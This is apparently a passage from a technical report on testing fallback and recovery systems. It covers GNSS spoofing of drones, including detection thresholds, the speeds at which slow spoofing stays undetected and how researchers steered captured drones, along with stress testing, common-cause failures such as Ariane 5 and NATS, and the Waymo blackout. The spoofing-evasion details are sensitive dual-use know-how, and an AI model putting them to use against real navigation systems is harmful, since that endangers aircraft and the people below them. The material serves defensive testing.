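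Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, reproduced the effect by running the real ArduPilot software on simulated drones. They shifted the drones' satellite-derived position by 2 to 20 cm per second, and the autopilot's built-in checks never reacted. However, a separate monitor that analysed the autopilot's own record of these disagreements after the flight detected all 20 attacks at each speed. It raised a false alarm in one of the ten flights without an attack. With so few flights, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%.

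An independent position source, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, makes slow spoofing harder but still leaves the attacker some room. Park and Yoo derive how much. Suppose the camera's position drifts by up to γ per second over a flight of length *T*. To avoid false alarms, the trigger has to tolerate a disagreement of γ*T*. If the attacker starts at time *t*ₛ and pushes the satellite position at speed *v* in the same direction as the camera's drift, the drift hides part of the attack, and the disagreement at the end of the flight is *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − γ*T*. The trigger therefore fires only if

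*v* > 2γ / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

For a camera that drifts by 1 cm per second, a 20-minute flight and an attack that starts after five minutes, the limit is 2.7 cm per second. An attack just below that speed can move the drone 24 metres without setting off the trigger. In simulation, random noise in the camera's position raised the limit by 1.3 cm per second. These figures are for the worst case, in which the attacker knows or guesses which way the camera is drifting. But the formula assumes a constant speed, and an attack that began slowly and then accelerated took 5.7 times as long to detect.

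Drones that fly in a group could check one another's satellite-derived positions against the measured distances between them. This fails if the attacker shifts all of those positions by the same amount in the same direction, because the distances between them don't change. One such detector flagged this attack 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

### Setting the trigger

A stricter trigger detects smaller attacks but also fires more often when nothing is wrong. Say the survey drone compares its satellite and camera positions once a second, and in normal flight the difference varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A spoofer adds a constant offset in one direction, and the trigger fires if the difference in that direction exceeds a threshold. If each reading is independent, the average times are:

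| Threshold | Flying time between false alarms | Time to detect a 3-metre offset | Time to detect a 1-metre offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 44 seconds | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| 3 metres | 12 minutes | 2 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 4 metres | 9 hours | 6 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 5 metres | 40 days | 44 seconds | 9 hours |

If attacks happen once per 1,000 flight hours, a 4-metre threshold produces more than 100 false alarms for each attack. Pilots may start to override the fallback, and every needless landing carries risk. A sensitive trigger also helps an attacker who wants to force the drone down, since a small disturbance is enough.

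Waiting for several bad readings in a row seems to help. With a 2-metre threshold and three consecutive readings, false alarms come about once a day and the drone detects a 3-metre offset in about four seconds, both better than with a single reading above 4 metres. The improvement is smaller in practice because real sensor errors tend to last for several readings. An attacker can also evade the rule indefinitely by disturbing two readings out of every three.

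A real drone has a similar gap. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, studied the source code of the 3DR Solo, a consumer drone whose software is based on ArduPilot's. Ten times a second, the drone compares its satellite speed with the speed its motion sensors predict. Each bad check adds one to a counter, each good check subtracts one, and the fallback starts when the counter reaches ten. A steady fault therefore triggers it in about a second. But if nine bad checks alternate with nine good ones, the counter never passes nine and the fallback never starts, although half the checks are bad. It is unclear whether an attacker could produce this pattern by radio. A receiver that loses its signals can take tens of seconds to find them again, so the interference would have to disturb the measured speed without breaking reception.

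*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in machines controlled by software, notes that attacks are often intermittent and precise, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances using statistics alone.

Bhatti and Humphreys show how a designer can set the threshold from an acceptable rate of false alarms. Their detector compares a ship's satellite position with a prediction from its compass and speed log, squares the disagreement and scales it by the normal variation. If the detector runs a test every *T*ₛ minutes and the crew accepts one false alarm every *M* minutes on average, each test may give a false alarm with probability *T*ₛ/*M*. For a position with two coordinates, the threshold is then

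λ = −2 ln(*T*ₛ/*M*)

With a test every 100 minutes and one false alarm a month, λ is about 12. Allowing only one false alarm a year raises it to about 17, so a larger deception can go unnoticed.

The time between tests also matters. If tests are too frequent, the ship drifts too little between them for any one result to stand out, but if they are too far apart, the attacker can finish before the next one. Bhatti and Humphreys considered attackers who push a ship sideways at 0.1 to 1 metre per second, and found that testing about every 100 minutes was best for a ship that must stay within 3 km of its track. Even then, the worst of these attacks had a 67% chance of pushing the ship past the limit undetected. An attacker pushing at 1 metre per second needs only 50 minutes to cover 3 km, so about half of such attacks would fall entirely between two tests. The worst attack's chance of success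 exceeded 90% with a limit of 400 metres and was close to zero with a limit of 7 km. Comparing satellite data with compass and speed is therefore not enough for a ship with little room, however well the designer tunes the threshold.

### Ending the fallback with a false signal

Noh and colleagues also tested what happens when a drone in its fallback receives satellite signals again, but false ones. They had government permission to transmit, and wanted a way to lead hostile drones away from places such as airports. They began with a crude spoofing signal that made the drones lose the real GPS satellites. All four models switched to a fallback, but they differed in how they left it:

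| Drone | Fallback | Response to the false signal |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 | Hovers without satellite navigation | Returns to hovering by satellite |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers using its optical sensors | The same, but only once the testers also jam GLONASS, the Russian satellite system |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its mission after about a minute |
| 3DR Solo | Holds its altitude by air pressure | Stays in the fallback until the pilot changes the mode |

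Once a Phantom was using the false signal to hover, the testers could steer it. If they moved the false position east, the drone flew west to correct the apparent drift. They steered the Bebop by making it seem to have left its planned track. The Solo's recovery rule protected it from such attacks, so they had to prevent its fallback from starting by aligning the false signal with the real one and keeping the counter below ten. In field experiments and simulations, they steered all four models to within 20 degrees of a chosen direction.

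The Solo's rule is the safest of these against a false recovery, but it relies on a pilot whom a jammer may have cut off.

### Withdrawing permissions at once and restoring them slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, discusses forced recovery in weapons in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. His example is a loitering munition, which circles an area and attacks targets within limits that a commander has approved. When its radio link and satellite navigation fail, the software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then one clean position arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores permission as soon as a reading crosses back over the threshold, an enemy who can influence that reading can influence when the weapon may attack.

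Oktenli proposes withdrawing a weapon's permissions at once and restoring them slowly. The designer lists the conditions for each type of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. If a mandatory condition fails, permission for that action ends. It returns only after good evidence has lasted for some time, independent sensors agree, an operator gives new approval, or some combination. Each restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it, so it lapses if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon acts. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

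US policy already requires the armed forces to test autonomous weapons against adaptive opponents. Oktenli wants those opponents to attack the recovery rule while testers plot the weapon's permissions over time. The testers would look for permissions that shrink too late, return too early or switch back and forth under pulsed interference. They would also check whether old evidence still counts after a software change, and whether a brief clean interval restores a permission that the overall evidence does not support.

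An enemy who knows the rule could jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies to this objection that a weapon with full permissions would not defeat the jamming either, and would only act on poor information. Designers should instead give the weapon useful tasks that don't require permission to attack, such as tracking a target, relaying data or moving to a set area. The weapon should lose only the permissions whose own evidence has failed, so one with several independent onboard sensors might still attack some types of target. These measures limit what the enemy gains, but jamming still prevents any attack that depends on satellite navigation, and the designer has to accept that to avoid hitting the wrong target.

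### An example with pulsed interference

Suppose the survey drone's fallback starts when signal quality falls below 27 dB-Hz. The simplest recovery rule ends the fallback as soon as the quality rises above 27 again. A designer can add a higher threshold for recovery, here 35 dB-Hz, and then a waiting time, so that the quality must stay above 35 for 60 seconds. The table shows how often the fallback starts in 15 minutes and what share of that time the drone spends in it. For simplicity, the receiver responds instantly, the drone hovers instead of landing, and the quality between pulses is 40 dB-Hz.

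| Interference | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and a 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alternates between 25 and 29 dB-Hz every 5 seconds | 90 starts, 50% | 1 start, 100% | 1 start, 100% |
| A 10-second pulse every 30 seconds | 30 starts, 33% | 30 starts, 33% | 1 start, 100% |
| A 1-second pulse every 60 seconds | 15 starts, 2% | 15 starts, 2% | 1 start, 100% |
| A 1-second pulse every 90 seconds | 10 starts, 1% | 10 starts, 1% | 10 starts, 68% |

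Two thresholds stop the switching when the signal hovers around a single level, but a strong pulse crosses both and still causes a switch. The waiting time prevents switching if the next pulse arrives before the wait ends, but one second of jamming per minute is then enough to keep the drone in its fallback. So the enemy in the objection to Oktenli's proposal does not need to jam continuously, and Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate. An attacker who knows the waiting time can also jam for one second every 90 seconds, so that the drone resumes its survey for 29 seconds and stops again.

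Lengthening the wait after each relapse would reduce the switching, but it would make the drone even easier for an attacker to keep in its fallback. No waiting time solves both problems, so how much the drone can still do in the fallback matters, which supports Oktenli's reply.

A waiting time also does not protect against a steady false signal, which can easily last 60 seconds. Before the drone resumes satellite navigation, it should compare its position according to the satellites with its position according to the camera. But this check cannot detect an offset smaller than the error that the camera estimate has built up in the meantime.

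### What to measure

A tester who records only whether the fallback started will miss most of these attacks. More useful measurements are:

| Measurement | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | The time from the start of the attack to the start of the fallback, and how far off course the drone is by then |
| Missed entries | The share of demands on which the fallback never starts |
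| False entries | Starts per flight hour without a demand, and how little interference an attacker needs to cause one |
| Early recovery | The share of returns to normal while the interference, or an error it caused, is still present |
| Permissions over time | What the drone may do at each moment, compared with what its evidence supports |

Suppose a spoofer transmits for 100 seconds. The drone starts its fallback after 8 seconds, but 70 seconds into the attack it accepts the false signal and resumes its survey. Its log shows a successful start and recovery. A plot of its permissions shows that it flew with full permissions for 38 of the 100 seconds, 30 of them after the false recovery. To draw that plot, the tester needs equipment that the attack cannot affect to record the drone's true position and the interference. In another article, Oktenli likewise calls for permission controls that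 testers can exercise on a range and reviewers can examine after a mission.

### Red-teaming and automated search

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and change their methods according to what they find. When Noh and colleagues tested the Phantom 4, their first spoofing attempt failed to end the drone's fallback. A tester with a fixed script would have recorded a pass, but they noticed that the drone's app still showed a weak signal from four satellites, guessed that these were Russian, jammed them too, and succeeded.

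A program can search for attacks in a similar way, with many more attempts. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed a method that looks for the most likely way for a system to fail in simulation. At each moment, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's manoeuvres. It receives a score for the whole run:

score = Σ log *p*(disturbance) + bonus for a failure, or − miss distance if there is none

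Here *p* is the probability of each disturbance in ordinary operation. The miss distance guides the program towards failures before it has found any, and the first term steers it towards likely failures.

Lee and colleagues tried this on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. Like a fallback, it acts only in rare emergencies. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with similar computing time found none. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the one told to climb was now below the other and climbed towards it. The program was choosing manoeuvres to cause collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate.

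The method can also compare two versions of a system by rewarding runs in which only one of them fails. In 27,000 runs, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with the older system. When they searched for near-collisions that happened only with the older system, they found 39. A drone maker could use the same technique after an update to look for attacks that only the old version withstood.

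The score needs a change before it suits deliberate attacks. A jammer is extremely unlikely to pulse in time with the drone's trigger by chance, so the first term would steer the search away from that case. The tester can keep that term for the wind but replace it with limits on the attacker's power, equipment and knowledge for the jammer. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers the method's use for ships, includes hostile actors, weather and sensor noise among the possible disturbances.

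Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also found that the search tends to return failures that no system could have avoided, and that it keeps returning the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the score, the search found a wider range of failures. For the survey drone, the score could exclude crashes that even a perfect fallback could not have prevented.

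In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (2026), Hickey and Vlahopoulos also searched for varied attacks. They simulated a military convoy vehicle that uses its own software to follow a leader. They blocked its GPS data, shifted its reported position by a fixed amount, or added an error that grew with time. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most useful tests and recombines them in the next round, chose when each attack began, how long it lasted and how large it was. It selected for attacks that did severe damage, differed from one another and produced an even mix of failures.

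By the last round, an offset of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to make the follower fail. That is well within the 10 metres of error that many defences treat as normal. The follower left its path, fell too far behind, ran out of time or completed the route badly. The search found many more such conditions than random changes to the data did. To test a fallback, a maker could use the same kind of search with a score that rewards late triggers and early recoveries.

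### What an unsuccessful search proves

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, at least in the simulator, and the maker can replay the attack on real equipment. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when their program found no collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Such a result applies only to the attacks the program could try, the simulator it used and the time it ran. Like other tests that look for faults, it also gives no probability of failure on demand.

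A maker can test the search itself by planting known weaknesses, much as Taylor and colleagues put old bugs back into drone software. If the search finds all 20 planted weaknesses, the maker can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of weaknesses like those. Unknown weaknesses may be harder to find, because the planted ones are limited to those somebody has already thought of.

For small parts of the system, a maker can prove how the fallback behaves instead of relying on search. The Solo's trigger counter has only 11 values, so a program can check every possible sequence of good and bad readings and prove which ones never start the fallback. Lee and colleagues note that such proofs cover the whole model but become impractical for large and complex systems. The proofs also don't show whether a real jammer could produce a given sequence, so that still requires a radio test.

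When a human red team fails to defeat a drone's fallback, the result means little unless the report also states how long the experts tried, what equipment they had, and whether they could read the source code or practise on their own copy of the drone. Noh and colleagues assumed an attacker who had studied every drone model on the market in advance, a much stronger opponent than a red team that gets one afternoon with an unfamiliar drone.

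## Failures that hit the primary system and its fallback together

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both the normal system and its backup, often with no attacker involved. By contrast, an attacker who wants to defeat a drone's satellite receiver and its camera has to jam one and blind the other. The common cause may be a shared part, such as the survey drone's battery. It may also be an input that neither system can handle, a mistake that two programmers made separately, or hundreds of machines needing the same help at once. Testers who examine each system on its own tend to miss these failures.

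### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose a protection system has two channels, each of which fails on one demand in 1,000, and the system fails only if both do. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that hit both, those causes alone contribute 10⁻⁴, and the remaining independent failures add (9 × 10⁻⁴)², which is less than 10⁻⁶. The system is then about a hundred times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent, and only about ten times less likely to fail than a single channel.

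| Share of each channel's failures that also hit the other | Chance that both fail on a demand | Chance that the backup fails, given that the primary has failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

The last column matters most for a fallback, because the system needs it only when the primary has failed. Testing each channel separately can't supply that figure. Even 2,995 trials without a failure on each channel, enough to support a limit of 10⁻³ for both, wouldn't show how much their failures overlap. A better method is to make the primary fail in many realistic ways and count how often the fallback fails too. If a tenth of the primary's failures also disable the fallback, 30 such trials have a 96% chance of including at least one double failure. The 30 trials have to reflect the real mix of causes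 rather than repeat one convenient fault.

Two channels can fail together even if they share no parts. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain that some demands are harder than others for any design. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on 10% of the hard demands and never on an easy one. Each channel then fails on 0.1% of all demands, and both fail together on 0.01%. If the primary has failed, the demand must have been hard, so the backup's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

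### Programs written separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to avoid shared software bugs through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

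Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

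Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than average. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those cases, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. The Californian program would have added nothing as a backup for the Virginian one, at least if any wrong result counts as a failure. The least reliable of the 27 programs would have been a better backup, because it shared only 36 of the Virginian program's failures even though it failed about ten times as often as the Californian one. Choosing a fallback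 by its own failure rate can therefore be a mistake.

About half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs. These shared bugs came from plausible misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the second point in the calculation can be either between the other two or at one end. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already debugged.

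Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of the method criticized the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what they had done. They had concluded only that nobody should calculate reliability as if the versions failed independently, not that separate versions were useless. Littlewood and Rushby also think many people drew too negative a lesson. Airbus flight controls use diverse software and have flown for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the parts where that diversity applies.

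It is still hard to tell how much diversity helps a particular system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the tests needed to measure very high reliability directly would take too long, and that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent at that level for the same reason.

N-version programming also stayed rare because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than those written by students at two universities did, so a developer should measure how often the versions make the same mistakes before relying on the vote.

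### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way round the problem for systems that pair a complex channel with a much simpler one. Their example is the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. They give its required failure probability as 10⁻³ per demand, less strict than the 10⁻⁴ that Salako and Zhao discuss. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no dangerous faults.

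The assessor therefore asks a different question about each channel. For the complex channel A, *p*_A is the probability that it fails on a random demand. For the simple channel B, *p*_B is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that some demand exists on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, the assessor assumes the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. So

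probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

With *p*_A = 10⁻³ and a 1% doubt that B is free of faults, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Multiplying is valid because B either has a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives. A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, but a hard demand can't put a fault into B. If B instead had a known failure probability of 1% per demand, the assessor could not multiply, because B might fail on the same demands as A.

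Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. For example, an assessor who finds a gap in the hazard analysis will trust both channels less. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are still enough to set a cautious limit. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extend the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

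Under this argument, the evidence for perfection comes mainly from a precise specification and a proof that the design meets it, and a single genuine failure in testing refutes the claim. A system that acts when either channel triggers it will produce more needless shutdowns, and the calculation does not cover anything the channels share. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which software handled false spikes in sensor data badly and had no diverse backup. On the survey drone, even a flawless landing routine would let the aircraft hit the ground too fast if it took its height from the same faulty sensor as the autopilot.

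### Identical backups and the same bad input

Many backups are identical copies of the primary, so a software bug is in both from the start.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and motion, had identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup unit failed first, when its software tried to store a number related to horizontal velocity that was larger than 32,767, the maximum the storage space could hold. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The rocket's main computer treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

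The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. It came from Ariane 4, where the value being converted could never grow so large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The engineers had protected four of the seven conversions at risk and left this one unprotected because they believed it had a wide margin. They had also specified that a unit should shut down after any software error. That makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, since a healthy backup can take over, but here it shut down two units that were both, in the Board's words, "still healthy".

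If a tester had injected a fault into one unit, for example by cutting its power, the other would have taken over and the tester would have recorded a pass. A ground test that simulated the flight, with one unit on a turntable and simulated acceleration signals from the planned Ariane 5 trajectory, would have exposed the bug. Nobody ran this test, because the unit's specification did not include that trajectory. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced both units with software models, partly on the grounds that the real units had already qualified. The Board accepted the technical reasons as valid but thought the engineers should have given up some precision to test the real units.

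Britain's air traffic service, NATS, had a similar failure on 28 August 2023. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, traces it to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software that prepares plans for controllers had to find where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidate exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. DVL was in the original plan, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

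The secondary system had its own room, power supply and data feed, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware as the primary. When it took over, it received the same plan as the primary and also disconnected. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

A queue that fed the system then prolonged the failure, because it deleted a plan only after the system had processed it successfully. Each time engineers reconnected the software, the queue sent the same plan and the software failed again. NATS staff did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

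NATS fell back to typing in flight data by hand. The fallback was safe, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. But staff could process only about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route, and staff had to spend their effort updating flights already in the air. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

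NATS and the manufacturer said that nobody could reasonably have found this case before it happened, and that the software had handled more than 15 million plans without it. By the 3/*n* rule, 15 million plans without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in five million. At 800 plans an hour, that rate would still stop the system about once every 260 days. None of those plans tested how the secondary system would respond to a plan that had just stopped the primary.

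The defence is also weak because NATS had identified the danger. Its design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed this when writing the code. The panel expected tests by either company to catch the omission. Another test would have required no knowledge of waypoints. Testers could have caused any critical error in the primary, then let the secondary receive the same message. With hindsight, the manufacturer agreed that the design should have prevented this. NATS replied that the software couldn't safely skip one plan because it couldn't tell whether others were affected. The panel recommended that NATS review which of its systems have diverse software. Its radar and aircraft radio systems already do, but cost has been the main obstacle for flight plans.

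### When every car needs help at once

NATS's manual fallback worked for individual plans but could not handle all of them. The same weakness can appear when many machines have working fallbacks that depend on one shared resource. It affected Waymo's driverless taxis during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also waits for a person in a remote assistance centre to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

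According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started to recall some cars because its own facilities were losing power. Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

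The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them were in the blackout area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. According to the agency, one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

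To see how such a backlog forms, suppose 20 agents each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. With 300 cars, about 30 requests arrive each minute and the agents keep up. With 800 cars, 80 would arrive each minute if all the cars kept moving. Instead, cars stop and wait until only 400 are driving, the most the agents can serve. The other 400 are stopped in the road, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. A trial with 300 cars would not reveal this backlog.

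Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio of one agent for every 43 cars means little without the number of requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that a US senator questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

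Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected early on that the handling of the request queue contributed to the delays. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause even longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in the order they arrive might clear a car to move while another still blocks its way. Other experts suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, but a longer blackout could easily cause both a surge in requests and a loss of phone service.

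Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the invented example, halving the requests per car would remove the queue without adding another agent. The drawback is that the cars now make more of these decisions without a human check.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure (Fortune, 2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that Waymo could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations, and both wanted extra permit requirements as fleets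 grow. Koopman also suggested mock disaster drills with city officials present, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A load test of the assistance centre would have exposed the weakness. Waymo could have simulated a blackout across a third of the city, sent requests from several hundred virtual cars to real agents, and measured the waiting time as the number of cars increased. Such a test needs no cars on the street and no dark signals. A test of one car at one dark signal would have passed, as it did thousands of times on the day. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence about the car's driving, but the blackout tested the assistance centre only once, and the centre failed.

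The test also has to cover other things the cars share, including mobile networks, depots, chargers and recovery crews. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state has since decided to penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The rule gives companies a reason to run such tests but does not require them to prove anything in advance.

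### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon had a failure of the same kind around 2001 and concluded that it should avoid fallbacks almost entirely. Its website had begun to show shipping times for every product. The supply-chain database that provided them could not handle so many queries, so each web server kept recent answers in a cache, a fast local store. If its cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

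AWS reports that after some months of normal service, all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server fell back to querying the database, which locked up and took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping times. A test that disabled one cache would have passed, because the database could easily handle one more server.

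Gabrielson's argument against fallbacks has five premises:

1. Testers find it hard to reproduce the conditions that call for a fallback, especially when they involve many machines.
2. The fallback can itself fail, so it only improves the odds.
3. It often makes an outage wider or longer, because it puts new load on a system already in trouble.
4. It must be worse than the primary in some way, or engineers would use it all the time, and a crisis is a bad moment to accept something worse.
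5. Its bugs stay hidden until an unlikely set of events reveals them, perhaps years later.

He concludes that engineers should usually spend the effort on making the primary more reliable. *Modes Considered Harmful*, an earlier Amazon essay (2006), illustrates the fourth premise with a program that tries to send a message and, if that fails, saves it to disk to send later. Its designers don't save every message because that would be slow. But if the delay is unacceptable in normal operation, the essay argues, it will hardly be acceptable during a failure. The program should save every message first and then send it. It then works the same way all the time, and an outage does not suddenly increase the load on the disk.

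The first, second and fifth premises apply to a drone as much as to a website. The third depends on what the fallback shares with other systems. A drone that switches to its own camera puts no load on other drones, but a robotaxi that asks for help adds to the load on a service that other robotaxis share. The fourth premise is the weakest outside data services. A camera is normally worse than satellite navigation but is better under jamming. The database, by contrast, was no better able to carry the traffic after the caches failed than before.

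Amazon's alternatives also rely on failures being harmless. A web service can return an error and let the customer's software try again, but a drone in the air can't leave its landing to someone else. Gabrielson accepts that the physical world needs fallbacks, such as airport staff writing flight times on whiteboards when the display screens fail.

Another of his alternatives is to send data out before anyone needs it. AWS gives its servers security credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the supply of new credentials stops. NATS's four-hour store of flight data worked on the same principle, but flights, unlike credentials, change while the data is stored. NATS estimated that it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it had stored.

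A data service can run both mechanisms all the time because two databases can process the same query at once, and customers can use either result. On the survey drone, only the camera software can run this way, because the drone can't stay jammed and its operator would not want it to land every few minutes.

### Failure drills in live systems

When a system can't do without a fallback, AWS's rule is to exercise it as often as possible in the live system, with real users. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down some of its live servers. Drills like these find problems that a test laboratory lacks, such as a full disk or a missing settings file. *Modes Considered Harmful* gives both as reasons why code that worked when its author tested it may fail six months later. AWS publishes no figures for how many faults its drills have found, so the case for them rests more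 on this reasoning than on measured results.

A drill that is too small can also give false reassurance. Waymo had in effect been through several unplanned drills during smaller power cuts, and the confirmation checks worked in all the ones it describes. Shutting down one server at a time would not have revealed Amazon's problem either.

Engineers can learn about a large failure from a small drill if they measure load as well as success. Suppose a company has 1,000 web servers, and switching off the caches on ten of them uses another 5% of the database's capacity without customers noticing. If the load grows in proportion, losing all 1,000 caches would demand five times what the database can supply. The engineers can increase the drill in steps, stop well before the limit, and either enlarge the database or remove the fallback.

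The survey drone's operator could run a drill at the end of each flight by withholding satellite data from the autopilot and letting the drone land by camera. At 300 flights a year, the drills would test the fallback 300 times, while it is otherwise needed only once every two years. If it fails on 1% of landings, the operator should expect three failures a year with the drills and one every 200 years without them. The drills are worthwhile only because a failure during one does much less harm, since satellite data is still available and the autopilot or a safety pilot can take over when the drone drifts.

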